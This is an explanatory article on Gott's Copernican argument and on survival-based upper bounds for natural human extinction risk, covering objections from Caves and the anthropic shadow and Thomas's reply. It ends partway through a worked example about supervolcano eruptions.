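# Gott's Copernican argument in estimates of human extinction risk

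## Gott's rule and what it says about humanity

Gott's Copernican argument is a way to estimate how much longer something will last solely from how long it has already lasted. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III published it in *Nature* in 1993, and its best-known application is to the human species. It rests on the Copernican principle, the assumption that an observer's place or time is not special. Astronomers had long applied this principle to places, reasoning that the Earth is not the centre of the universe and that our galaxy is probably an ordinary one. Gott extended it to moments in time. Later writers on extinction have mostly used humanity's survival record differently. In 2019, for example, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used it to derive an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes.

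Gott had the idea in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that, since he had come at no particular moment in the Wall's life, there was a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of it, and therefore that the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later, and Gott recalled in *A grim reckoning* (1997) that this success led him to publish his reasoning.

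### From a random moment to a factor of 39

For the published version Gott moved from even odds to 95% confidence, the usual scientific standard. Call the thing's past duration t_p, its future duration t_f, and the total of the two T. If the present is a random point in the total lifespan, the fraction t_p/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and there is a 95% chance that it lies in the middle 95% of that range, between 1/40 and 39/40. At the early end, one fortieth of the lifespan has gone and thirty-nine fortieths remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the late end the proportions are reversed, and the future is 1/39 as long as the past. This is Gott's rule:

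t_p/39 < t_f < 39 t_p, with 95% confidence.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule gives it between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, points out that this fits the record of other species well, although the rule uses no data about them: *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, the Neanderthals 300,000, and mammal species 2 million on average. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the top of the interval is about 1,500 times the bottom, so most lifespans would fall inside it.

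An obvious objection is that the present is special because space travel, genetic engineering or computers might secure the species for good. Gott replied that a century full of discoveries is a likely one to live in, since people make discoveries and most people live when the population is high. But he thought anyone was very unlikely to live in the very century of a discovery that guaranteed humanity a billion more years, because nearly everyone who ever lived would live after it.

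The same reasoning gives the chance of any particular future, and this is the more useful form of the rule. The future will be longer than Y times the past exactly when the present falls in the first 1/(1+Y) of the total lifespan. So

P(t_f > Y t_p) = 1/(1+Y).

With Y = 1, the chance of lasting as long again is 1 in 2. With Y = 39, the upper end of the 95% interval, the chance is 1 in 40. If humanity is 200,000 years old, Y for the next hundred years is 100/200,000, or 1/2,000. The chance of surviving the century is then 1/(1 + 1/2,000) = 2,000/2,001, and the chance of extinction within it is 1 in 2,001, or about 0.05%. This figure covers every cause of extinction, because the calculation doesn't depend on any particular cause. It also changes with the age assumed for humanity, and an age of 300,000 years gives 1 in 3,001.

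### The same rule from Bayes's theorem

Gott's first derivation takes no account of what one already believed about the thing's lifespan. P. Buch complained of this in a letter to *Nature* in 1994, and Gott replied with a Bayesian version. In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities they give to the hypotheses before considering the new evidence. They then apply Bayes's theorem by multiplying each prior probability by the hypothesis's likelihood, which is how probable that hypothesis makes the evidence, and rescaling the results to add up to one. Gott illustrates this with two urns, one holding balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other balls numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone picks an urn at random and draws ball number 7. The likelihoods are 1/10 and 1/1,000, so the odds shift from even to 100 to 1 in favour of the urn with 10 balls.

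For lifespans, the hypotheses are the possible values of T. Gott uses a prior proportional to 1/T, which the statistician Harold Jeffreys had recommended for a positive quantity of completely unknown size. This prior gives every order of magnitude the same probability, so a lifespan of 1,000 to 10,000 years is as probable as one of 1 million to 10 million. The likelihood is zero for any T shorter than the present age, t_p. For longer lifespans it is also proportional to 1/T, because a longer lifespan contains more moments at which one might have observed it. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and normalizing gives a density of t_p/T² for T above t_p. The probability that T exceeds (1+Y)t_p is then 1/(1+Y), as before.

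The philosopher Toby Ord has used a Gott-like prior for extinction risk this century. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) calls the argument remarkable but notes that it depends on "knowing exactly nothing". Any further fact about the kind of thing in question requires another update, after which the simple 1/T² form generally no longer holds.

Gott's rule also implies a hazard rate, which is the chance of ending per unit of time, given survival until then. For a species, this is the extinction rate. A radioactive atom has a constant hazard rate, so its age does not help predict how much longer it will last. Under Gott's rule, the hazard rate at age t is 1/t, so it falls with age. For humanity it is now 1 in 200,000 per year, and it would be 1 in 400,000 per year if the species reached an age of 400,000 years.

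Gott's argument is easy to confuse with another "doomsday argument", by Brandon Carter and John Leslie. Theirs is based on a person's birth rank among all the humans who will ever live, while Gott's is based on elapsed time. The Carter–Leslie argument can also be applied to any prior, and always shifts it towards an earlier end. Gott's argument, as the philosophers Monton and Kierland explain in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, comes with its own prior, and may well lead a pessimist to expect humanity to last longer.

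### Caves's objection

The physicist Carlton Caves read a *New Yorker* article about Gott in 1999 and thought its predictions could not be right. His reply, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000), begins with cases where we already know the answer. Gott's rule gives a stranger celebrating her 50th birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. For a 30-minute timer that has been running for 20 minutes, the rule gives a two-thirds probability that at least 10 minutes remain, when exactly 10 do.

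His diagnosis is clearest in a second paper of the same name, Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*. Imagine a vast collection of things of one kind, started at random times and all still going. Half of them are in the first half of their lives, and one in forty is in its first fortieth. That is true whatever the distribution of lifespans, and Caves does not dispute it. But it is a statement about things whose ages one has not looked at. On learning that a particular thing has age t_p, one should set aside all the members of the collection with other ages, and how the remaining ones divide depends on how long things of that kind tend to last. If Π(t) is the prior probability of lasting at least a time t, the chance of lasting a further Y t_p is

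Π((1+Y)t_p) / Π(t_p).

One strikes out the lifespans that are already too short and keeps the old beliefs about the rest. The Copernican principle has dropped out.

Caves argues that the Bayesian derivation fails because it omits a selection effect. Long-lived things are more likely than short-lived ones to be in progress at a random moment, so finding one in progress should multiply the prior by its total duration T, which cancels the 1/T in the likelihood. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Nick Bostrom (2002) notes that he had raised both complaints, the missing prior and the missing selection effect, in 1997.

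After the correction, recovering Gott's rule requires a prior proportional to 1/T². Caves considers this prior right for something with no identifiable time scale, and says Gott's rule is the best option available in that case.

Gott's defence addresses the same point. He borrows a puzzle from Jeffreys in which a traveller in a strange town boards tram number 100 and wonders how many trams there are. Jeffreys's prior gives an even chance of 200 or more. If the town is the traveller's own, big towns deserve extra weight because more people come from them, and Caves says Gott left out this weighting. Gott agrees that it matters when one knows the distribution of town sizes. But he shows that when one does not know even the typical size, averaging over that ignorance gives the 1/n prior again, even with the weighting included. This amounts to applying the scale-free prior after learning that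 the thing is in progress, and Caves observes that Gott's rule then follows. Gott and Caves therefore disagree less about the mathematics than the tone of their exchange suggests. They differ over which things have no known time scale.

Gott argues that his rule can be applied to humanity because nobody has actuarial data on other intelligent species. Bostrom thinks this is plainly false, because we know a good deal besides our age that bears on our survival. Caves thinks our prospects depend mainly on what people do now and in the future. Whether we use Gott's rule or other evidence matters most for near-term risk. Gott also calculates the range for humans as a random mammal species, with an average lifespan of 2 million years and a constant hazard rate, and gets a 95% range of 50,000 to 7.4 million more years. The upper end is almost the same as under his rule, but a hazard rate of 1 in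 2 million per year is about 1 in 20,000 per century, a tenth of what his rule gives.

Philosophers still disagree about Gott's argument, and Bradley Monton has changed his mind about it. In *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), Monton and Roush called the argument self-refuting and faulted Gott for assuming that the human race will not last forever. In 2005 Monton added a note saying that he now thought the argument "mostly right" in the absence of other information. In a later paper, he and Kierland imagine a visitor to a geyser park who knows nothing about how long geysers last, but sees a sign beside each one saying how long it has been erupting. If one has been erupting for minutes and another for years, the visitor would surely expect the second to continue longer. Monton and Kierland defend this inference, and agree that Gott's exact numbers should not be used where better information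 is available, as with marriages.

### Calibration and accuracy

Gott has always pointed to his record of predictions. On the day his paper appeared, he listed the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows then running, and a later study tracked the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. Ord reports that by 2016, 42 of the shows had closed, all within their 95% intervals, and 94% of the leaders had left office within theirs, assuming that none of the few remaining would serve past the age of 100.

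Caves was not persuaded. For *Cats*, which had run for 3,885 days, the interval was 100 days to 415 years, which he thought too wide for a correct prediction to be impressive. He looked instead at how probable the rule makes long futures. At the end of November 1999, when *Cats* was still playing, the rule gave it a one-in-five chance of running for at least another 68 years, but it closed the following year.

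Caves also offered Gott a bet on six dogs, each more than ten years old, from the 24 that Caves's colleagues owned. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered 2-to-1 odds, at $1,000 a dog, that the six would not. Gott declined, and in 2008 Caves confirmed that all six had died before doubling their age. Gott replied that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and that across the whole sample he expected at least 22 of his 24 intervals to hold.

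Both of them can be right, and Ord's analysis shows how. Estimates are well calibrated if they are too high and too low as often as they should be, and accurate if they tend to be close to the truth. Suppose that in every year of a person's life someone estimates that the years remaining will equal the years already lived. The estimate is too low in the first half of the life and too high in the second. This is true of every life, so the estimates split evenly whatever the distribution of lifespans. The 95% intervals behave in much the same way. Gott reports that, according to actuarial tables, they should hold for 96% of the people alive in 1993.

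Yet the rule predicts human lifespans badly. It gives a child of five another five years and a woman of 80 another 80. Ord shows that the estimate with the smallest average error is the median remaining lifespan for things of that age, taken from their survival curve. Gott's rule matches this estimate only when the chance of surviving to time t falls off as 1/t. The curve for people is very different because they grow frailer with age. Broadway shows and prime ministers are an easier test, but good calibration in any such test gives little support for using the rule to forecast the survival of one species of known age. The rule would also pass on any large sample of dogs or people picked without regard to age.

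Another part of Ord's paper gives a better reason to take the figure of 1 in 2,001 seriously, without using the Copernican principle. Suppose a thing has a constant but unknown hazard rate, and one's prior is uniform over all rates from zero up to some maximum. The longer the thing survives, the less credible high rates become, because they make such long survival improbable. Averaged over the possible rates, the chance of surviving to time t eventually falls as 1/t, and the effective hazard rate is again 1/t. This effective rate falls because the observer learns more about the thing's true rate, which stays constant. The corresponding density of lifespans is proportional to 1/T² for long lifespans, which is the prior that Caves said Gott's rule requires. Applied to humanity, this argument replaces the assumption of a random moment with the assumption that the hazard rate has been constant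 for 200,000 years and will stay the same for the next hundred.

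## An upper limit on natural extinction risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, also start from a constant hazard rate, but they put no prior on it. They cite Gott for the idea of learning from humanity's survival time, but they use that time to work out which extinction rates are too high to be credible, rather than to predict how long humanity will last, as Gott did. The result is an upper limit on natural risk only, meaning risk from dangers that our ancestors also faced, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

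More direct methods are unpromising. *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. One could list the natural hazards, estimate the chance that each would kill everyone, and add the chances up, but the estimates would be very uncertain and the list might be incomplete. Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that many of the known hazards were discovered only in the last hundred years, and that he saw no particular sign of such discoveries coming to an end. An estimate based on survival time includes the undiscovered natural hazards, because humanity was exposed to them too during the 200,000 years it has survived.

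### Deriving the bound

If a species has a constant extinction rate of m per year, its chance of surviving for t years is e^(−mt). Palaeontologists have found that this model fits the lifespans of many groups of species fairly well. If humanity's extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 per year, its chance of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about two in a billion. At a rate of 1 in a million per year, the chance would be e^(−0.2), or 82%.

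Snyder-Beattie and colleagues measure each rate by its relative likelihood, which is how probable the rate makes humanity's survival so far, divided by how probable a baseline rate makes it. Their baseline is 1 in 100 million a year. Survival for 200,000 years is almost certain at that rate, so the relative likelihood of any higher rate is practically e^(−mt). To find the rate at which it falls to some chosen level L, set

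e^(−mt) = L, so that m = ln(1/L)/t.

For L = 0.1, the logarithm is about 2.3. Dividing by 200,000 gives 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 87,000 a year. For L = 10⁻⁶, the logarithm is about 13.8 and the rate is 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, which the paper rounds to 1 in 14,000 a year. Over a century, these rates come to about 0.1% and 0.7%. This is close to what Ord (2015) said in an earlier talk, *Will we cause our own extinction?*, where he put natural extinction risk below 1% a century and probably below 0.1%.

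The second standard is 100,000 times as strict as the first, but the rate it excludes is only six times as high, because likelihood falls exponentially as the rate rises.

The figure of 200,000 years is based on fossils of anatomically modern humans found in Ethiopia. A skull from Morocco, with some more primitive features, is about 315,000 years old. One can also count from the split with the Neanderthals or from the origin of the genus *Homo*. The upper limit is inversely proportional to the length of the record, so these earlier starting points lower it.

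| Starting point | Years survived | Annual rate with relative likelihood 0.1 | Annual rate with relative likelihood of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopia) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans (Morocco) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split with Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

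The figures for the genus deserve less weight than the others. *Homo* survived for two million years while several of its species, including the Neanderthals, died out. Its long history therefore puts an upper limit on the chance of losing the whole genus, which is lower than the chance of losing any one species.

A relative likelihood of 0.1 means that a species facing that rate would last this long about one time in ten, not that there is a 10% chance of the rate being that high. Finding the probability of the rate itself requires a prior. Someone who initially gave even odds to a rate of 1 in 87,000 and the tiny baseline rate should end up giving the higher rate a probability of 1 in 11, while someone who initially favoured the higher rate by 10 to 1 should end up undecided. For a rate of 1 in 14,000, it would take initial odds of a million to one in its favour to end up undecided. Snyder-Beattie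 and colleagues can therefore reasonably speak of near certainty that the rate is below 1 in 14,000, but only of "modest confidence" that it is below 1 in 87,000.

The upper limit is not a forecast, because the likelihood e^(−mt) is greatest when m is zero, and survival alone can therefore never show that the risk is above any particular level. The hazard rate implied by Gott's rule, 1 in 200,000 a year, has a relative likelihood of 37%. That rate fits the record well enough, but a rate a hundred times lower fits somewhat better.

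If the rate varied, the same calculation still gives an upper limit on its average over the whole period. That limit also holds for today's risk if technology has made people safer from nature. It fails only if the natural risk today is higher than it was, on average, for our ancestors.

### Checks against other species and past catastrophes

If the limit is right, species like ours should not typically die out at a higher rate, and events capable of killing everyone should not happen more often than the limit allows. Estimates from mammal fossils run as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which is a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. Another fossil estimate is 0.4. Methods based on molecular family trees, which some biologists dispute, give 0.023 for mammals in general and between 0.2 and 0.4 for primates. All of these are far below 1 in 87,000 a year, the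 limit based on 200,000 years. But the highest is above 1 in 870,000, the limit based on two million years, so the mammal data support the first limit better than the second.

Hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct relatives, seem to have died out faster than most mammals. Their species have a median span of 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in it. A species with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, the more cautious upper limit for *Homo sapiens*, would last 14,000 years on average. At the less cautious limit of 1 in 87,000, it would last 87,000 years. Both limits are therefore well above the risk that the hominin spans suggest. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that our own lineage probably drove some of the other hominins to extinction, in which case part of their risk came from humans.

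The upper limit can be compared with how often each kind of catastrophe occurs. Asteroids at least 1 km across hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and those at least 5 km across about once in 6 million. Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava, occur about once in 32 million years. Dangerous supernovae and gamma-ray bursts occur about once in 100 million and 170 million years, respectively.

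Supervolcanoes are harder to reconcile with these ceilings. An older estimate put eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 1.1 million years, but a newer one puts them at one every 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that the newer rate exceeds their most cautious ceiling, but it is slightly below that ceiling of 1 in 14,000 per year. It is about five times the ceiling of 1 in 87,000. At the newer rate, about a dozen such eruptions would have occurred in the lifetime of our species.

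They answer that most eruptions of this size could not have killed everyone. The most severe of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago. Some researchers have argued that it caused a crash in the human population, but archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it. Most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time either, with eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans as possible exceptions. The apes provide useful evidence because people could be here to study the question even if an eruption had wiped out the orangutans.

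Later work supports this conclusion. Seth Baum's *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) lists three more eruptions in the last 100,000 years at or slightly above the newer study's threshold, in New Zealand, Japan and Guatemala. It also cites climate modelling in which Toba cooled the inhabited parts of Africa by less than 4°C, where an earlier model had the whole world cooling by 8 to 17°C. Humanity's survival of several such eruptions looks less like luck if their effects were this mild. The volcanic events that geologists have linked to mass extinctions are flood basalts, which are much larger.

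The last check is the frequency of mass extinctions. Five major ones have occurred in the past 541 million years, or fewer than one per 100 million years. Including 13 lesser ones raises the frequency to about one per 30 million years, still hundreds of times below the upper limit inferred from humanity's 200,000 years of survival.

### The argument in *The Precipice*

Ord (2020) brought the argument to a wider public in *The Precipice*. He takes humanity to be about 200,000 years old, or 2,000 centuries. If the natural extinction risk were 1% a century, the chance of surviving all of them would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. The true risk must therefore be well below 1% a century.

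The book puts natural extinction risk below 0.34% a century with high confidence. A species facing exactly that risk would have about a one in a thousand chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, so this ceiling lies between the two upper limits in the 2019 paper. The book's best guess is under 0.05% a century. That limit is 1 in 2,000, practically the same as the 1 in 2,001 from Gott's rule.

This kind of best guess depends on the formula as well as the survival record. Baum uses a different formula that statisticians have proposed for cases where no failure has yet occurred. It sets the chance of failure in each period at 1/(3n), where n is the number of periods so far. For 200,000 years, this gives 1 in 600,000 a year, or about 1 in 6,000 a century, which is a third of the figure from Gott's rule. All these guesses are low, but we cannot tell from survival alone which is best.

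*Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (AlterNet, 2020) reports that Ord's estimate for all natural causes combined is lower still, at about 1 in 10,000 for this century. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he said that the total could not really be much higher than that. Humanity's survival for 2,000 centuries does not justify such confidence by itself, because a species facing a risk five times as high, 1 in 2,000 a century, would still have a 37% chance of surviving that long. Ord therefore needs other evidence too. People now live in such varied environments that perhaps only an event on the scale of a mass extinction could end the species, and the five major mass extinctions correspond to a rate of about one per million centuries. The risks from particular hazards also look small. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of the asteroids more than 1 km across, and they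 put the chance of one hitting the Earth in the next hundred years at about 1 in 120,000.

Ord's 1 in 10,000 also covers more than extinction. It is an estimate of existential risk, which includes other ways of permanently destroying humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. Humanity's 200,000-year survival record cannot put the same upper limit on the risk of collapse, because civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 of those years.

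### Has natural risk risen?

Ord thinks that natural risk has, if anything, fallen. He told Wiblin and colleagues that for about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years humans lived only in Africa, where a change in that one continent's climate might have wiped them out. They have since spread across the world, grow many kinds of crops and have new technologies. His argument is persuasive for asteroids and eruptions, at least as causes of extinction.

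The survival record is less persuasive for disease. David Manheim, whose argument Baum takes up, pointed out in 2018 that a lethal pathogen in the distant past might have killed one isolated group and spread no further. Such outbreaks could have happened many times without leaving a clear archaeological trace. The same pathogen could now cross the world by air. People also catch new diseases from animals, and today's larger population has more contact with wildlife and keeps livestock in factory farms. The survival record is therefore compatible with a high risk from natural pandemics today.

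Ord accepts much of this, agreeing that people may now be more likely to start and spread pandemics. But he notes that the germ theory of disease, antibiotics and quarantine reduce the risk, and says it is hard to be sure how it all balances out. He therefore leaves pandemics out of his total for natural risks and gives naturally arising ones a separate estimate, also about 1 in 10,000 this century.

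Baum extends the objection to almost every natural hazard. He thinks society has changed much more than the hazards themselves, since it would be an odd coincidence if they had intensified just as civilisation arose. Solar storms are the clearest example. The storm of 1859 disrupted telegraphs, and estimates of how often storms of that size occur range from once in 100 years to once in 500. Humanity has therefore lived through between 400 and 2,000 of them, nearly all without harm because there was no equipment to damage. A storm today could disable power networks, satellites and pipelines. Eruptions can also do new kinds of damage, such as closing the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route, or striking Taiwan, where much of the world's semiconductor industry is. Even a small asteroid might start a nuclear war if a government mistook the explosion for an attack, and Baum found seven impacts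 between 1990 and 2018 that prompted some kind of military reaction.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had anticipated the general point, and named both diseases spread by travel and asteroids mistaken for attacks. They reply by asking how much modern conditions would have to have increased the risk. Suppose someone claims that a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. The past risk can hardly have been above 1 in 14,000 a year, so modern conditions would have to have multiplied it by more than 14. With the ceiling of 1 in 870,000 from the genus *Homo*, the increase would have to be more than 870-fold.

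The upper limit is most useful for testing extreme claims. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, or almost 10% a century, is far above the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year, so it would require the risk to have risen. Someone who put the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 1,000 a century, ten times Ord's estimate, would be claiming about 1 in 100,000 a year. That is below the ceiling, so the estimate is possible without any increase in risk.

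A risk that starts close to zero can also easily grow by a large multiple. When diseases could not cross oceans, they had almost no chance of killing everyone, and solar storms could not cause blackouts before people used electricity. For hazards like these, past risk is a poor guide, and one has to examine how they would cause harm now. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also observe that if human activity pushes a natural risk to more than twice the ceiling, most of that risk comes from the human contribution. One could then count it as anthropogenic and leave the ceiling on natural risk intact. Ord treats pandemics in much the same way, and acknowledges that he draws the line where the survival argument stops working. This is consistent, but it means that the ceiling cannot be used to decide which hazards count as natural. Baum suggests that it may be better to abandon the distinction between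 natural and anthropogenic risk.

Baum's examples, however, mostly threaten civilisation, and he considers collapse more likely than extinction in these scenarios. He gives no total for natural risk and calls his conclusions tentative. His objection would raise the estimated risk of extinction only if modern people were worse than their ancestors at surviving without modern systems. Baum imagines a future population with no subsistence farmers, hit by a catastrophe that only subsistence farmers could survive. This is possible, but someone would have to show that this particular weakness exists.

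Even Baum gives the survival record some weight. It shows that people with simple technology survived one or two glacial cycles and several very large eruptions. It also makes it unlikely that natural events nobody could survive, including undiscovered ones, are frequent. The only known natural hazard that nobody could survive is a nearby stellar explosion, and Baum cites an estimate of about three in a billion per year for its probability.

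## Whether survivors can learn from their own survival

The upper limit rests on the idea that a species with a high extinction rate would probably not have lasted 200,000 years. Some writers object that survivors are not entitled to reason this way, because only a species that still exists can examine its survival record. It will find that it survived whether the extinction rate was high or low, so this finding cannot show what the rate was. In Ord's interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Wiblin imagined thousands of inhabited planets, 99% of which are wiped out, with the people on the rest all remarking how low the risk is.

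The alleged error is an observation selection effect, a possible bias that arises because observers can see only histories that allowed them to exist.

### Evidence from the age of planets

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, raised the objection against an argument that particle accelerators are safe. Physicists had reasoned that the Earth has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions at far higher energies than accelerators can reach. Tegmark and Bostrom answered that we might find the Earth intact even if something sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, because ours could have escaped by chance.

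One way around the problem is to look for evidence that does not depend on our own survival. For example, no other planet in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and people could have been here to notice if one had. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, is a harder case. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive.

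Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed as evidence. If vacuum decay destroys regions of space at a constant rate of 1/τ, the chance that a region is still intact at time t after the Big Bang is e^(−t/τ), so frequent destruction would leave most observers on planets that formed early. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that at a risk of 50% a century, observers who appeared ten centuries sooner would have been about a thousand times as likely to get that far.

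The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using an estimate of when habitable planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that if τ, the average time between such catastrophes at a given place, were below 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on planets that formed so late. If τ were 1.1 billion years, only 0.1% would. They concluded that such catastrophes strike a given place at most about once in a billion years.

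The argument originally covered planet-destroying catastrophes in general. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that an asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists. If asteroids strike at a constant rate, a planet has the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years whenever it formed, so the Earth's late formation provides no evidence about the risk from asteroids. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent, among others, for spotting loopholes. They rely on the formation date for vacuum decay and on other evidence for the other catastrophes.

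The method is ingenious, but it covers only catastrophes that would permanently sterilise a planet. It would not cover an eruption that killed every human but left some other life alive.

### The anthropic shadow

Scientists usually estimate the risk of eruptions and impacts from the geological record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this record makes the world look safer than it is. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that would have left nobody to observe them, such as an impact by a body 100 km across within the last million years. We could never find the crater from such an impact, so in their view the lack of one does not show that these impacts are improbable.

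Their simplest model has a single catastrophe, with a chance P of happening in some past period and a chance Q that humanity survives it. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that it happened, given that we are here, is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, this comes to 1/11. Survivors would see such a catastrophe in only one period in eleven, although the true chance is one in two, so an estimate based on their record would be too low by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. If they are right, the upper limit on natural risk is worthless, because extinction by definition leaves no survivors.

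### How long observers take to appear

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure the bias. Their answer depends on the length of the record, because survivors will always find that their species has survived, but not necessarily that it has survived for 200,000 years. When Ord made this point in his interview, Koehler objected that people with a much shorter history might not have had time to become clever enough to ask. How much survivors can learn from the record therefore depends on how long a species takes to produce observers, meaning members who can collect and analyse data on its survival, for instance by dating fossils.

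The 2019 paper replaces the original likelihood with an adjusted one. This is the probability that a species lasts t years, given that it lasts long enough to produce observers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate it under four models:

- Observers appear by chance, with the same probability each year, as they might if language came from a single lucky mutation.
- The yearly probability rises over time, perhaps because the population grows.
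- Several chance steps have to happen in sequence, such as the development of tools, culture and language.
- Observers appear after a fixed time, with no element of chance.

In the model with a single step and a constant chance, the correction is small. If observers take 20,000 years to appear on average, the relative likelihood of an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year rises from one in a million to 2.3 in a million. One might expect the evidence to drain away as the average wait grows to millions or billions of years, but it doesn't. In the limit, the adjusted likelihood of an extinction rate m becomes

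e^(−mt) (1 + mt).

This adjusted likelihood falls to 0.1 when mt is about 3.9, compared with 2.3 for the unadjusted likelihood. The adjustment raises the corresponding ceiling from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 51,000. It raises the stricter ceiling only slightly, from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

Lucky survivors of a high extinction rate would have appeared early. If the rate is 1 in 1,000 a year and observers would take a million years to appear on average, nearly every species dies out without producing any. The few that produce observers must do so before they go extinct, so they do it after only about 1,000 years on average, and can then expect to last about another 1,000. Their average lifespan is thus about 2,000 years instead of 1,000, and hardly any of their members would find that their species had already survived 200,000 years.

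Each additional slow step adds a wait of about 1,000 years, so a long enough chain of steps could produce a long record even at a high extinction rate. But at a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the model needs 16 steps, each taking ten million years on average, for observers to expect a record like ours. The chance of observers appearing within 10,000 years would then be less than one in a trillion, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it unrealistic to be that confident that observers wouldn't appear so soon.

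A fixed waiting time can remove most or all of the evidence that survival provides. If observers always need τ years (here a waiting time on Earth), then every species with observers has lasted that long, and only the years since then count. For an extinction rate m and a record of t years, the adjusted likelihood is e^(−m(t−τ)). If observers need 190,000 years, only the last 10,000 years of humanity's 200,000-year record count. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the likelihood of that record rises from e^(−20), about 1 in 485 million, to e^(−1), or 37%, so the record no longer rules that rate out.

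| How observers appear | Annual rate with relative likelihood 0.1 | Annual rate with relative likelihood of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Almost at once (no correction) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| By one extremely slow chance step | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| After exactly 190,000 years | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 720 |
| After exactly 200,000 years | No limit | No limit |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find the fixed-time model implausible because nearly all biological and cultural processes involve some chance. Someone who uses the model to defend an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 must accept that humanity survived against odds of 485 million to one, while denying that observers had even that small a chance of appearing early.

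They also cite archaeology. Symbolic art, ornaments and geometric blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but parts of Africa have signs of art and advanced tools from as early as 164,000 years ago. Some communities were therefore more than 100,000 years ahead of others, which counts against a strict timetable for human development. It is weaker evidence against a long minimum wait, because making art is much less advanced than dating fossils, and no community learned to date fossils until modern times. The comparison with other mammals helps here, because the extinction of some unrelated species millions of years ago would have done little to prevent people from evolving and finding its bones.

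### Thomas's reply

All these corrections assume the existence of observers before considering the record. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this is a mistake and that no correction is needed. In Thomas's view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it does not matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence.

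Thomas illustrates this with a fishing net. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and catches only fish longer than six inches. She can't learn anything about smaller fish from her catch, and the anthropic shadow seems to put us in the same position. But if Sarah knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so what she should believe also depends on what she can infer from the holes. For humanity, the equivalent of the holes is that anyone is here to examine the record, and Thomas thinks this is strong evidence of a low risk.

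His main example is close to the model used by Ćirković and colleagues. Before each generation there is a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with a known chance Q. Jack belongs to a late generation and counts the eruptions so far. Thomas makes three claims:

- **A.** Life's long survival is evidence that dangerous eruptions are rare.
- **B.** Given that survival, the observed frequency is evidence of a true rate somewhat higher than the observed one, because the histories of survivors tend to contain unusually few eruptions.
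- **C.** These effects cancel, so Jack should believe that the true rate is close to the observed one.

Suppose there have been eleven generations and one eruption, and that Q, the chance of surviving an eruption, is 1/10. Compare values of 1/2 and 1/11 for P, the chance of an eruption in each generation. The chance of surviving all eleven generations is 0.14% if P is 1/2 and 39% if P is 1/11, which favours the lower value by about 281 to 1. Among survivors, the chance of exactly one eruption is 39% if P is 1/2 and 10% if P is 1/11, which favours the higher value by about 3.9 to 1. Together, the two results favour the lower value by 72 to 1. One head in eleven coin tosses favours a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by exactly the same ratio.

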